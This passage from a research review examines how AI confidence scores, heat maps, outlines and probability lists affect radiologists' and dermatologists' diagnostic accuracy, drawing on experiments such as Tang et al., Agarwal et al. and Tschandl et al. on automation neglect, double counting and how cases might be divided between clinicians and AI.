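People tended to follow displayed confidence, whether or not it was justified, in several unrelated tasks, and physicians probably do the same to some extent. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to physicians, because it depends on how good the user is compared with the AI. In most of these experiments, the AI was more accurate than the participants, often by a wide margin. Physicians may be as good as the software, and they usually know the patient's symptoms and history, the kind of additional knowledge that Zhang and colleagues thought their participants lacked. A calibrated score could therefore help physicians more than it helped the census workers. It could also help them less if they give the AI's advice too little weight, a possibility examined in later experiments with radiologists.

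The stakes are higher in the clinic than in these experiments, and they also depend more on the kind of error. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 cents for either kind of wrong answer. Wynants and colleagues put the benefit of detecting an ovarian cancer at 16 times the harm of an unnecessary operation. A display that produces the most right answers could still be a bad one for doctors if the remaining errors are missed cancers.

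Physicians are also much less likely than Li and Steyvers' participants to learn from experience how to correct a miscalibrated score. The participants learned within 50 rounds because they found out immediately whether the AI had been right, and it was wrong half the time. Only about 1 in 200 women screened for breast cancer has it, so 50 consecutive mammograms would usually include no cancer. A radiologist may also wait months for a diagnosis, or never hear of one.

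The researchers also knew the answers to the tasks. Even the white blood cell experiment treated the unanimous opinion of three specialists as the truth, but doctors may most want help with images on which specialists disagree.

The alignment theorem applies to physicians because it makes no assumption about who is deciding. But it shows only that harmful reversals are possible, not that they are common in medicine. To learn how common they are, a hospital would have to record its doctors' confidence before they saw the AI's score, then compare the confidence and the score with the eventual diagnosis.

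## Chest X-ray displays compared: text, score, outline and heat map

Experiments with radiologists test more directly how a confidence score affects clinicians. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces on lung nodule and mass*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) had ten radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a confidence score. They used a commercial product from Annalise.ai, which is now sold under the name of Harrison.ai, the company that argues for showing scores.

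### Three displays against no AI

The radiologists, eight specialists and two trainees, looked for lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) and larger masses on 140 X-rays. They read the X-rays without AI or with one of three displays, with four weeks between readings so that they would forget the images. The first display gave the AI's result as text. The second added a confidence score, which Tang (2023), in a conference poster with the same title, calls a "confidence bar". The third also marked the location with an overlay. The score and the overlay appeared only when the AI reported a finding.

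| Display | Radiologists' AUC | Change from no AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | | |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 | below .001 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 | .46 |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 | .66 |

The AUC here measures the radiologists' performance, not the software's.

The journal abstract and the poster give opposite counts for the X-rays. In the abstract, 81 showed nodules confirmed by tissue samples and 59 were normal on CT. In the poster, 81 were negative and 59 positive. The abstract is probably right, since it gives the method of confirmation for each group, and the numbers in the poster seem to be swapped. This matters little for the AUC, which compares pairs of one positive and one negative X-ray, because there are 81 × 59 = 4,779 pairs either way.

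### Why only one of two equal changes was significant

Text raised the AUC by 0.05 and text with a score lowered it by 0.05, but only the rise was statistically significant. Differences of the same size can have different P values if the experiment measured one more precisely than the other. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. It is calculated from the difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

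The standard errors, estimated from the P values, are about 0.07 for text with a score (P = .46) and less than 0.015 for text alone (P < .001). The true effect of text alone is therefore probably a gain of between 0.02 and 0.08, while the effect of text with a score could be anything from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.08.

Suppose five radiologists gain 0.04 with text and the other five gain 0.06. The average gain is 0.05, and P is far below .001 because everyone improved by about the same amount. Now suppose six radiologists gain 0.05 with a score and four lose 0.20. The average loss is 0.05, but P is about .25 because most of the group improved.

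The real results must have varied even more than that. If all the variation came from differences between the ten radiologists, their individual changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is very large for an AUC. Perhaps one or two radiologists did very badly with the score, or there were too few readings with that display for a stable estimate.

The most relevant comparison for developers is between text alone (0.87) and text with a score (0.77), but Tang and colleagues compared each display only with no AI. The 0.10 difference would probably not be statistically significant, because the 0.77 estimate is so imprecise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text helped these radiologists, but only weak evidence that adding a score removed the benefit.

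### Why a score might cancel the benefit

If the score did do harm, it may be because low scores led radiologists to dismiss real nodules, but this is conjecture. Radiologists saw a score only when the AI had reported a finding, so a low score could only make the reported finding less convincing.

The choice of X-rays could have made this worse, because about 58% of them showed a nodule, far more than in ordinary practice. Suppose the software's scores were accurate for a clinic where 5% of patients have a nodule. By Bayes' rule, an X-ray with a score of 30% would then have a 92% chance of showing a nodule in this experiment (86% if the poster's numbers are right). A radiologist who believed the 30% score would doubt a finding that was very probably real. However, the scores may not have been calibrated for ordinary patients.

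Time pressure is another possible explanation. The radiologists had 25 seconds for each X-ray, which Tang and colleagues list as a limitation because it may have made the more complex displays harder to use.

Some evidence suggests that markings on an image take time to check. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray. One radiologist needed more than 25 seconds for about a quarter of these readings. But all three read the X-rays with boxes first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

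Time pressure also explains Tang and colleagues' results rather poorly. If it were the cause, radiologists should have done worst with the fullest display, but their AUC was slightly higher with it than with text and score. AI doesn't always slow radiologists down, either. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a comparison of commercial products in which three of five radiologists read significantly faster with AI, though overall accuracy did not improve.

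### Certainty as a number, a colour or both

*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* compared different ways of showing the same score. Five trainee radiologists read 249 chest X-rays from emergency patients three times, at least a month apart, always with Lunit's software. One display put a plain outline around each finding with the score beside it as a number. Another was a heat map whose colour stood for the score, and the third combined the two. (None of them marked findings below Lunit's default cutoff of 15%.)

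| Reader and display | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, outline and number | 68.2% | 75.2% |
| Trainees, heat map | 70.3% | 76.5% |
| Trainees, both | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 77.8% |

The combined display had significantly higher sensitivity (P = .007) and accuracy (P = .037) than the outline and number, but it was not significantly more sensitive than the heat map alone. Specificity was about 89% with all three displays.

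The experiment can't show whether certainty information helps, because every display included it and the trainees never read X-rays without AI. It also doesn't isolate the effect of using colours instead of numbers. A heat map fills the suspicious area with colour, so it may have been harder to overlook than a thin outline. The researchers suggest that the colour attracted attention.

The choice of display mattered less than the trainees' reluctance to accept the software's findings. The average trainee identified about 5 more of the 162 patients with a significant abnormality with the best display than with the worst. The software alone identified about 21 more than the average trainee did with the best display. It also raised about 26 false alarms among the other 87 patients, compared with 9 or 10 for the trainees, so they had some reason to be sceptical.

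These results conflict less with Tang and colleagues' than they seem to. In both experiments, adding a picture to a display that already had a score was associated with slightly better performance, though the difference in Tang and colleagues' experiment was uncertain. Only Tang and colleagues tested a display without a score, and performance was best with that display.

### Outlines without a score

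In another experiment, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with sham AI results that the researchers had prepared. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth saw through the cover story. The sham AI was wrong about 12 X-rays, labeling four with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal".

Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. When the AI called the cancers normal, the radiologists missed 33.0% if it showed only labels and 20.7% if it also drew boxes around areas it considered abnormal (P = .04). This difference is odd because the four X-rays had no boxes. The boxes on other X-rays may have saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for X-rays without boxes. But with five radiologists and four cancers, each condition had only 20 readings, so the difference is two or three readings. The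 session with boxes also always came last.

Adding boxes to the labels did not significantly reduce false alarms. For the eight X-rays that the AI wrongly called abnormal, radiologists recommended a follow-up CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI, 86.0% with labels and 80.5% with labels and boxes. With labels alone, the rate also fell to 80.5% when radiologists believed that the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file (P = .03). This fits the earlier suggestion that radiologists may go along with positive results to protect themselves in court.

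One of the three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' experiment followed the boxes very closely, agreeing with the simulated AI on 94.6% of the X-rays. On 12 X-rays, the AI missed a nodule and drew no box. This radiologist was right about 8 of them without the AI but only 2 with it. A score shown only beside reported findings, as in Tang and colleagues' displays, would not have helped, because the AI reported no finding on these X-rays.

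Less specialized doctors may gain more from annotations. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that annotations significantly improved chest X-ray reading by internal medicine and emergency doctors, while radiologists' slight improvement was not significant.

In a larger experiment, 220 American physicians received simulated advice on eight chest X-rays, always with a confidence percentage. Some saw boxes on the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were right 92.8% of the time and those shown examples 85.3%. When it was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had chosen the percentage at random between 65% and 94%, whether or not the advice was right, so physicians could not use it to spot wrong advice.

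### Scores combined with other information

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed images of arm and hand bones to 94 qualified and student radiographers (who take X-rays). Participants saw a heat map, then the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at examinations with an abnormality. The diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

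Ewals and colleagues showed radiologists confidence ratings for lung nodules on CT scans. Half of the radiologists also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margins and location as an explanation. Trust fell significantly in this group, and some of its members had noticed that the AI gave similar nodules different predictions. Yet they changed their assessments about as often as the other group. Their lower trust may have been a sign that they understood the software better.

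### Preference and performance

Eight of Tang and colleagues' ten radiologists preferred the fullest display, although they did no better with it than without AI. In Royal Melbourne Hospital's *artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans*, Tang warns against designing interfaces "simply based on user preference". *Design Cycle* reports that Annalise had refined its product through rounds of interviews with four to seven radiologists, which covered their attitudes to the confidence bar. Interviews like these can reveal that radiologists find a screen annoying, but not that it makes them less accurate.

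In the Lunit experiment, the combined display gave the best results and was also the favorite of three of the five trainees, though they rated it the most tiring to look at.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis, none of which included a confidence score. The top-rated method, a box with a written report, still led to wrong diagnoses in 32% of cases and partly wrong ones in another 20%. Heat maps led to the most wrong diagnoses and were rated below no explanation for speed and practical use. Participants saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so an unusually hard X-ray could have changed the ranking.

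Radiologists who use such software every day gave a different answer about heat maps. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists considered heat maps and confidence levels the most essential features, though one cared much less about the confidence level. The interviewers asked about both features, so the answers may overstate how much radiologists would miss them. One AI expert pointed out that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map marks the right place.

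The same radiologists warned against cluttered screens, and many wanted to form their own opinion before switching the AI's output on.

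## How radiologists combine an AI probability with their own judgement

A radiologist who forms an opinion before switching on the AI has two estimates for the same X-ray and must combine them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2026) measured how well radiologists do this.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Most of the 227 participants worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. Each read the chest X-rays of 50 or 60 past patients from Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a research model that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 X-rays. It uses only the image.

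The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which made four conditions. In the largest group, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. The Vietnamese radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of each patient. The other 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

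Radiologists gave their own probability for each finding on a slider, with labels from "Highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "Highly likely" (90% and above). They also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a short test, which included a question about what a probability of 80% means.

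Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai supplied the correct answers. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts, not with a confirmed diagnosis. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (in the heart or the centre of the chest).

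### Effects on accuracy and time

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' own probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate. Without AI or patient history, their probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the correct answer (0% or 100%). Showing the AI's probability increased this error by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while showing the patient's history reduced it by 0.9 points. The AI also made readings about 4% slower, or roughly 6 seconds per patient.

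There was something to gain, because the best statistical combination of the radiologist's probability and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88.

The average effect depends somewhat on how the correct answer is defined. When the researchers compared each radiologist with the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai experts, the AI outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions increased errors by 0.8 to 1.9 points. When they used the experts' average probability without rounding it to "present" or "absent", AI help reduced errors by 0.6 points. All these effects are small compared with the gain that seemed possible.

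### How a Bayesian reader would use the AI's number

A Bayesian reader follows Bayes' rule exactly, multiplying the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity, so the odds are 1/4. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of an opacity, or odds of 1, so what they noticed has a likelihood ratio of 4. The AI is calibrated and also gives 50%, so its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 too.

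Each of the two opinions raised the probability from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 4. If the opinions rest on independent evidence, the combined odds are 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, a probability of 80%.

However, the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image. If both estimates rest only on the same faint shadow, the AI's number adds no information and the combined probability should stay at 50%. If the AI has also found new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability should rise to 67%. A radiologist who answers 80% in both cases counts the shadow twice.

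Overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's can even reverse the direction of the update. The next table shows 200 imaginary patients, 100 of whom have an opacity. The radiologist gives each patient a 50% probability of having one. The table assumes that the AI's score already reflects everything the radiologist noticed, so the score is right for these patients too.

| AI score | Patients | Patients with an opacity | Correct probability | Answer if the opinions were independent |
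|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 5% | 17% |
| 40% | 75 | 30 | 40% | 73% |
| 80% | 85 | 68 | 80% | 94% |

In the middle row, the AI's score of 40% is twice the usual 20%, so on its own it is evidence for an opacity. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises their estimate from 50% to 73%. But among patients with this kind of shadow, a score of 40% is more common in those without an opacity (45 of 100) than in those with one (30 of 100). The score is therefore evidence against an opacity in these patients, and the radiologist should lower their estimate to 40%.

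Real radiologists may also know the patient's history, so the correct answer will not usually be the AI's score itself.

### Too little weight, and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues describe radiologists' behaviour with a formula:

ln(final odds) = *b* × ln(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + *d* × ln(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A Bayesian reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they already know. The researchers fitted the formula to data from the radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the likelihood ratio did not allow for what the radiologists already knew. Radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight ("automation neglect") and treated it as independent of their own reading ("signal dependence neglect").

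With these values, the radiologist in the example would move from 50% to 40% when the AI's score is 5%, to 56% when it is 40%, and to 67% when it is 80%. The AI's score improves the estimate for the 125 patients with a low or high score and worsens it for the other 75. The two errors partly offset each other for those 75, since a radiologist who gave the score full weight would have moved to 73%.

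Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who makes only this error, and weighs their own evidence correctly, never does worse on average with AI. Such a reader adjusts their judgement in the right direction but not far enough, so a Bayesian would also change any decision they change. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own, however, can move a reader in the wrong direction.

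The researchers then sorted the assessments by what would happen if a radiologist gave the AI's score full weight but ignored the overlap. In the table, negative numbers mean that radiologists' errors shrank.

| Update when ignoring overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
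| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The average effect of AI was close to zero because the three observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost nothing.

### Confident and uncertain predictions

Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's probability was below 20%, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. They also seemed to improve when it was between 60% and 80%, but not significantly, and too few patients scored above 80% to judge the effect there. The good evidence that confident predictions help is therefore limited to predictions that a finding is absent.

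The AI's probability helped radiologists who had been unsure but harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although a Bayesian reader would have lowered them. Double counting would produce this pattern. Only about 15% of the assessed findings were present, so even a score of 30% looks like evidence of disease.

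But the AI's scores may also have been too high. Among the 159 radiologists who read different patients in each condition, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, while by the experts' standard about 16% of patients had airspace opacity and 13% had cardiomediastinal abnormality. A looser standard, which counts a finding as present if the experts' average is above 30%, would add only about 6 points. Inflated scores would mislead even a radiologist who handled the overlap perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues checked that their results held after recalibrating the radiologists' probabilities, but they did not test a recalibrated AI. They also left open whether radiologists update badly or misunderstand what the AI's predictions mean.

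The experiment compared a probability with no AI at all. It can't show whether radiologists would have done better with a label.

### Other explanations of the same behaviour

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) suggests that probabilities take effort to process, so busy clinicians ignore them or fall back on rules of thumb. That may be true on a hospital ward, but it fits this experiment less well, because the radiologists had no time limit and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to their accuracy.

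Radiologists might instead report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, perhaps because they fear being sued for missing a finding. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) challenge the formula most directly in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI assistant displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". People changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a confident belief. The formula predicts the reverse, since someone who is almost certain should hardly change their estimate. Two other models of updating predicted people's answers better.

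This matters less for medicine than it might seem, because the participants were not experts and saw a label instead of a probability. The finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate also comes directly from the experiment and does not depend on the formula. The pattern Kovach and colleagues found might help explain why the AI harmed radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

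### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide cases between AI and radiologists, given how radiologists actually make decisions. For each X-ray, the AI's score determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's help. The calculation values a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, the median ratio implied by the participants' own decisions. If radiologists were Bayesian, the hospital would instead let the AI decide the clearest cases and show its predictions to radiologists in the rest.

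For airspace opacity, the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed finding. If that cost is below $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the most accurate division would lead to fewer costly errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

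Even where the AI's predictions helped radiologists, at scores below 20%, the AI was more accurate alone than a radiologist who could see its score. In the middle of the scale, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and more accurate still if they did not see its score. (Hiding only the uncertain predictions is a related idea, which a later experiment tests.)

The calculation considers one finding at a time, but a radiologist who has to look at an X-ray for one finding will check it for others too, so automating a single finding may save little time. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they knew the AI had sent them only the difficult ones. The argument for letting the AI decide alone relies on the experts' standard, by which the AI beat 78% of radiologists, and would be weaker by the standard based on other participants.

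*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing between the AI, a person and a combination of both. The method can adapt to changes in the cost of a person's time without retraining. In tests that included data on radiologists working with AI, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out in theory when to show an AI's prediction to people who ignore the overlap between its information and their own, and so count the shared part twice. If the overlap is small, showing the prediction always helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's judgements worse, so its predictions are better hidden until it improves. If it is high, showing them is never the best option. In all three cases, a sufficiently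 good AI does better alone, unless people learn to use it better. CheXpert dates from 2019, so a hospital with a stronger model might already get better results from the AI alone. But the theory leaves out radiologists' tendency to give the AI too little weight, which would reduce the harm from double counting.

### Differences between radiologists

Only 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings. Those who benefit are hard to identify, so a hospital would struggle to give the AI only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 15 findings for 140 participants from the same experiment. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and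 previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

Radiologists' skill without AI did not predict how much they improved with it, which is surprising because weaker radiologists have more room to improve. A study could easily find otherwise by mistake, because a radiologist who happens to read an X-ray badly without AI will probably do better on a second reading, whether or not the AI helps. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same patients, weaker radiologists seemed to gain significantly more, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used different patients for the two measurements.

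The AI's accuracy was a better predictor of whether its probability helped radiologists. When that probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their errors rose by 16.8 points, so radiologists often failed to recognize bad predictions.

Radiologists' errors rose by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but fell by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. This does not justify lowering the scores, which would be another form of deliberately uncalibrated advice. Yu and colleagues warn that the size and direction of the AI's errors are related to other factors, including how likely the finding was in the first place.

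Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data from all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Among radiologists whose average confidence matched their accuracy equally closely, the less accurate ones gained more from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. A difference of one standard deviation in accuracy went with a difference in gain of about 0.7 percentage points, and the same difference in how closely confidence matched accuracy went with about 0.5 points. These differences are not trivial, because the average gain was only 0.5 points.

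The result is fragile, although it is plausible that people who know when they are likely to be wrong can use advice better. Neither relationship was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists similar to the one in Yu and colleagues' analysis, and the relationship for confidence disappeared when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration. Martin also reports associations, so his analysis doesn't show that improving radiologists' self-knowledge would make AI more useful to them.

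### Experience and training

Radiologists in the experiment used an unfamiliar AI for a few dozen patients, and their habits might change with longer use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system while the system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. This suggests that radiologists give AI more weight as they get used to it, but not that they use it better, and patients' mortality did not change.

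No one appears to have tested whether training can correct the two errors. Everyone in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment received the same introduction to the AI, which evidently didn't prevent them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), readers practised on 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and whether the woman had cancer. This kind of training is more promising, but all the readers received it, so the study can't show what difference it made. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how the AI had been trained and how often it was right, and those participants updated in much the same way as the rest.

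Training would also have to correct both errors at once. If a course taught radiologists only to give the AI more weight, the radiologist in the worked example would do much better when the AI's score was 5%, moving to 17% instead of 40%. But when the score was 40%, they would move to 73% instead of 56%, which is even further from the correct answer.

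## Skin cancer diagnosis: full probability lists, single risk figures and certainty labels

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw either a probability for each finding or nothing from the AI. A dermatologist looking at a dark spot has to choose among several diagnoses, which gives designers more options. Software can show a probability for every diagnosis, a single probability that the spot is cancer, or words such as "strong evidence".

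### One network, several displays

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to sort magnified photographs of pigmented spots into seven diagnoses. Three count as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group of sun-related growths that includes actinic keratoses. The other four, including ordinary moles, are benign.

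The 302 participants came from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. They diagnosed batches of 28 images, four for each diagnosis, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

| Help | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
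| Network's probability of malignancy | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human readers chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

Similar images took the most time, and participants looked at fewer of them as the experiment went on.

The single figure probably failed because participants had to name the diagnosis, and a probability of malignancy doesn't identify a specific one. The table shows two invented spots, each with a 50% probability of being malignant.

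| Diagnosis | Spot A | Spot B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 46% | 2% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2% | 8% |
| Actinic keratosis group | 2% | 40% |
| Mole | 45% | 3% |
| Other benign diagnoses | 5% | 47% |
| **Total malignant** | **50%** | **50%** |

A doctor who sees only "50%" can't tell how the two spots differ. The full list shows that a mole and a melanoma are the only likely diagnoses for spot A, and that both are unlikely for spot B.

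Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the display should suit the task, and that a probability of malignancy may be useful for deciding whether to do a biopsy. Some of their data support this by showing that clinicians can apply a sensible threshold of their own to a percentage. When participants used the single figure to switch between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, they applied an average cutoff below 25%, although nobody had told them to use a low cutoff or how accurate the network was. This cutoff caught more cancers than a 50% cutoff would have, and it was closer to the one that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms.

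The percentages were less trustworthy because they were the network's raw output, without recalibration, and the researchers had weighted the diagnoses by frequency during training. The output could therefore overestimate the chance of cancer in a clinic where most spots are moles, as with the weighted models in the Lunit section.

### Did the numbers help, or only the names?

The full probability list includes the most likely diagnosis, but the single risk figure does not. No group saw that diagnosis without percentages, so the experiment can't show how much of the 13-point gain came from the percentages themselves.

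Showing participants only the name of the network's first-choice diagnosis might have been enough. Averaged over the seven diagnoses, the network was right 77.7% of the time, so participants who always copied its first choice would have done about as well as those who used the list (77.0%). When participants changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the network's first choice.

However, they switched more often when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. When the network's first choice differed from their diagnosis, they mostly kept their own only if it was the network's second or third choice. This suggests that they were reading the whole list. It could also be that images with obvious signs both produce high probabilities and make it easier for them to change their minds.

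Individual readers who saw the list were therefore no more accurate than the network alone. Tschandl and colleagues also simulated groups of three to five readers and combined their votes with the network's probabilities. The combination was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for the groups alone.

### Confident experts and misleading advice

Tschandl and colleagues measured how long each answer took and counted answers faster than the participant's own average as confident. They did not ask participants how confident they were.

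Among the 15 participants with more than ten years' experience, the list improved accuracy by 13.4 points when they were unsure and made almost no difference when they were confident (−0.7 points). They also changed their minds less often. When the network's top diagnosis differed from theirs, they switched in 29.8% of cases when confident and 53.9% when unsure. The least experienced participants tended to accept a diagnosis that contradicted their own even when they were confident.

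Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who feel sure should ignore the AI or not use it. That would be reasonable if the AI were no better than a confident expert, but 15 experts are too few to establish whether this is so. Experts may also have answered quickly because the image was easy, which would have left little room for the AI to help.

In another experiment with 155 participants, the researchers rearranged the probabilities for some images so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The list normally improved accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, but the misleading version reduced it by 6.3 points, and it misled experts too.

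This was a harsh test of showing probabilities. Swapping the numbers gave a wrong diagnosis the high probability that had belonged to the right one, so participants had no low score to warn them. A reasonably calibrated network would usually assign lower probabilities to its wrong diagnoses than to its right ones. The experiment better represents software failures on unfamiliar images, where a wrong diagnosis can still receive a high probability.

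### Stronger networks since 2020

A newer network, PanDerm, produced a similar result with the same kind of list. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), the accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80%, and PanDerm alone reached 81%. The least competent group gained 17 percentage points, and the most competent group gained 6.

All these experiments used selected images, and ordinary patients are harder to diagnose. The 2020 network named the right diagnosis for only 53.9% of photographs that patients had taken themselves. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports an accuracy of 56.7% for a first-generation network, 72.2% for PanDerm, and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience. A probability list from a first-generation network would therefore often have put a wrong diagnosis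 first, and an experienced dermatologist could have done better without it.

Experts also have less to gain from AI in general. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway* (2026), a review of reviews, reports that generalists detected 92.5% of cancers with AI help, up from 64.6% without it, but also raised more false alarms. For expert dermatologists, the share rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%.

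### "Strong evidence" of what?

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, expressed the AI's confidence in words instead of percentages. Their 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists or trainees, judged whether spots were melanomas or moles. They had no AI in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and also saw an explanation with a certainty label in the third. Most participants judged the same images in all three rounds, at least two weeks apart.

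The AI looks for visual features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the spot, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The researchers recalibrated its score for each feature. If a score was above 0.7, the display said there was "strong evidence" of that feature and outlined where it was. If no feature scored that high, the display showed only the highest-scoring one, with "some evidence". (Elsewhere the paper gives this wording as "weak evidence".)

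The label therefore described the AI's certainty about a feature, not about the diagnosis. Suppose the AI scores one melanoma feature at 0.95 and only just detects another. The AI needs two features to diagnose melanoma, so the diagnosis depends on the doubtful one, but the clinician sees "strong evidence" of the other. Chanda and colleagues would count this as a high-certainty prediction.

Participants rated their trust in each AI decision, and their confidence in their own diagnosis, from 1 to 10.

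| Average rating | AI certain | AI uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
| Trust, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 | −0.01 |
| Own confidence, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Own confidence, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |

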